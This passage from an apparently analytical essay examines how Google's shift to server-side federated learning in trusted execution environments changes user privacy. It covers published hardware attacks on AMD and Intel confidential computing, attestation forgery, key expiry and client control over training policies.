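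Their 2024 design also excluded attacks by people with physical access to the machines, because these need "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known remedy. The first reason is now weaker. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build a small circuit board that makes a server silently discard some of what it writes to memory. Someone can install it in minutes and then run the attack entirely from software. It interferes with protected machines from both AMD and Intel. On Intel's, the researchers also read a protected machine's memory and forged an attestation. The $159 doesn't include the cost of the research, but the team, which included a researcher at Google, has published the plans. The second reason still holds. After an earlier physical attack, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus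 Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because such attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop.

Other attacks need no tampering with the memory modules. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that researchers published in November. In Mior, a team at ETH Zurich interfered with an AMD processor while it was setting up its protections. This let them read and change a protected machine's memory, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious program's attestation match that of a harmless one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, classes it as a software-only attack, although it requires control of the server's startup firmware and a device such as a graphics card. In Skyfall, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD lists fixes for both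 dated August 12, but planned to send server makers a further firmware update for Mior in December.

A forged attestation is especially serious here because the key service uses attestations to determine who may decrypt people's text. Nobody has shown such an attack on Google's system, and its policies can require a minimum firmware version, which should exclude machines that lack a fix. But Google controls the servers, so it is best placed to carry out these attacks, and it is also the party the hardware is meant to guard against.

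Eichner and colleagues reply that privacy fails only if the hardware has a flaw and someone inside the operating company exploits it. This is a good answer to worries about a curious employee or a careless engineer, but it is less reassuring about a government order. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement as one way an attacker could reach the machines, and a court can't as easily order a company to hand over text that exists only on millions of phones.

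A determined operator could also attack users of the older system, by having the server use fake devices or send phones a doctored model. But each such attack targeted the people in a particular round and required some reconstruction of their data. A break of the new key service could expose every upload whose key had not expired. The EDPS saw a benefit in having no central store, because one breach is then unlikely to expose everything. That benefit now depends on the encryption holding. The new system probably protects users better against everyday misuse, but keeping the text on the phone was safer in the event of a rare but complete failure.

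*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, by researchers at the Japanese company LY Corporation, suggests a way to rely less on the server. An attacker can make protected hardware restart from an old saved state, and systems that prevent this by keeping several synchronized copies, as Google's key service does, need a lot of trusted code. The researchers propose that a few randomly chosen phones check the server's record in each round, so a dishonest server operator can't be sure that the phones it controls will do the checking.

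### How much control do clients have?

The 2026 system does not yet fully meet the 2024 definition. People can opt out of training, as they could before. But a phone uploads data if the policy is in the public log, even if the policy is a bad one. If Google published a policy with too little noise, outsiders could discover it and object, though perhaps only after phones had uploaded their data. The control therefore consists mostly of being able to detect Google's bad policies, which requires somebody to read them.

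The 2024 paper also set goals beyond this, including plain-language summaries of what each program does, detailed choices about which ones to allow, and access that users can revoke at once or that expires quickly. The system does set an expiry date. If keys last 30 days and data collection takes six, a program has 24 days left to produce results. Daly and colleagues describe this limit as "best-effort" because protected hardware has no trusted clock. A server that reports the wrong time after an upload could keep the data readable past the expiry date given to the phone. Eichner and colleagues had listed deletion at a user's request as future work.

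### What server-side training means for personal models

Local fine-tuning doesn't change at all, because it happens on the phone after the shared model is finished.

Training in protected hardware (a TEE) could make it easier to build models for groups, since a program there has everyone's data and could group people by how they write without revealing to Google who is in each group. The program could also repeat Google's fine-tuning study on the server by adapting a copy of the model to each upload, testing it on held-back text and releasing only noisy averages. A small group's model would still need as much noise as before.

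A separate model for each person fits this design less well. The operator receives whatever leaves the protected machines in readable form, and the programs are supposed to anonymize it first. A model fitted to one person can't meet that requirement, so the system would need to send it back encrypted so that only that person's phone could read it. Daly and colleagues mention generating synthetic data and running finished models as possible next uses, but not personal models.

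Google is preparing another kind of personalization on protected servers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a "persistent memory layer" for Private AI Compute, the company's service for running large models on private data. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that the memory is meant to give assistants continuity across devices. Such a memory is closer to retrieval than to federated learning, and the stored information would no longer be tied to a single phone.
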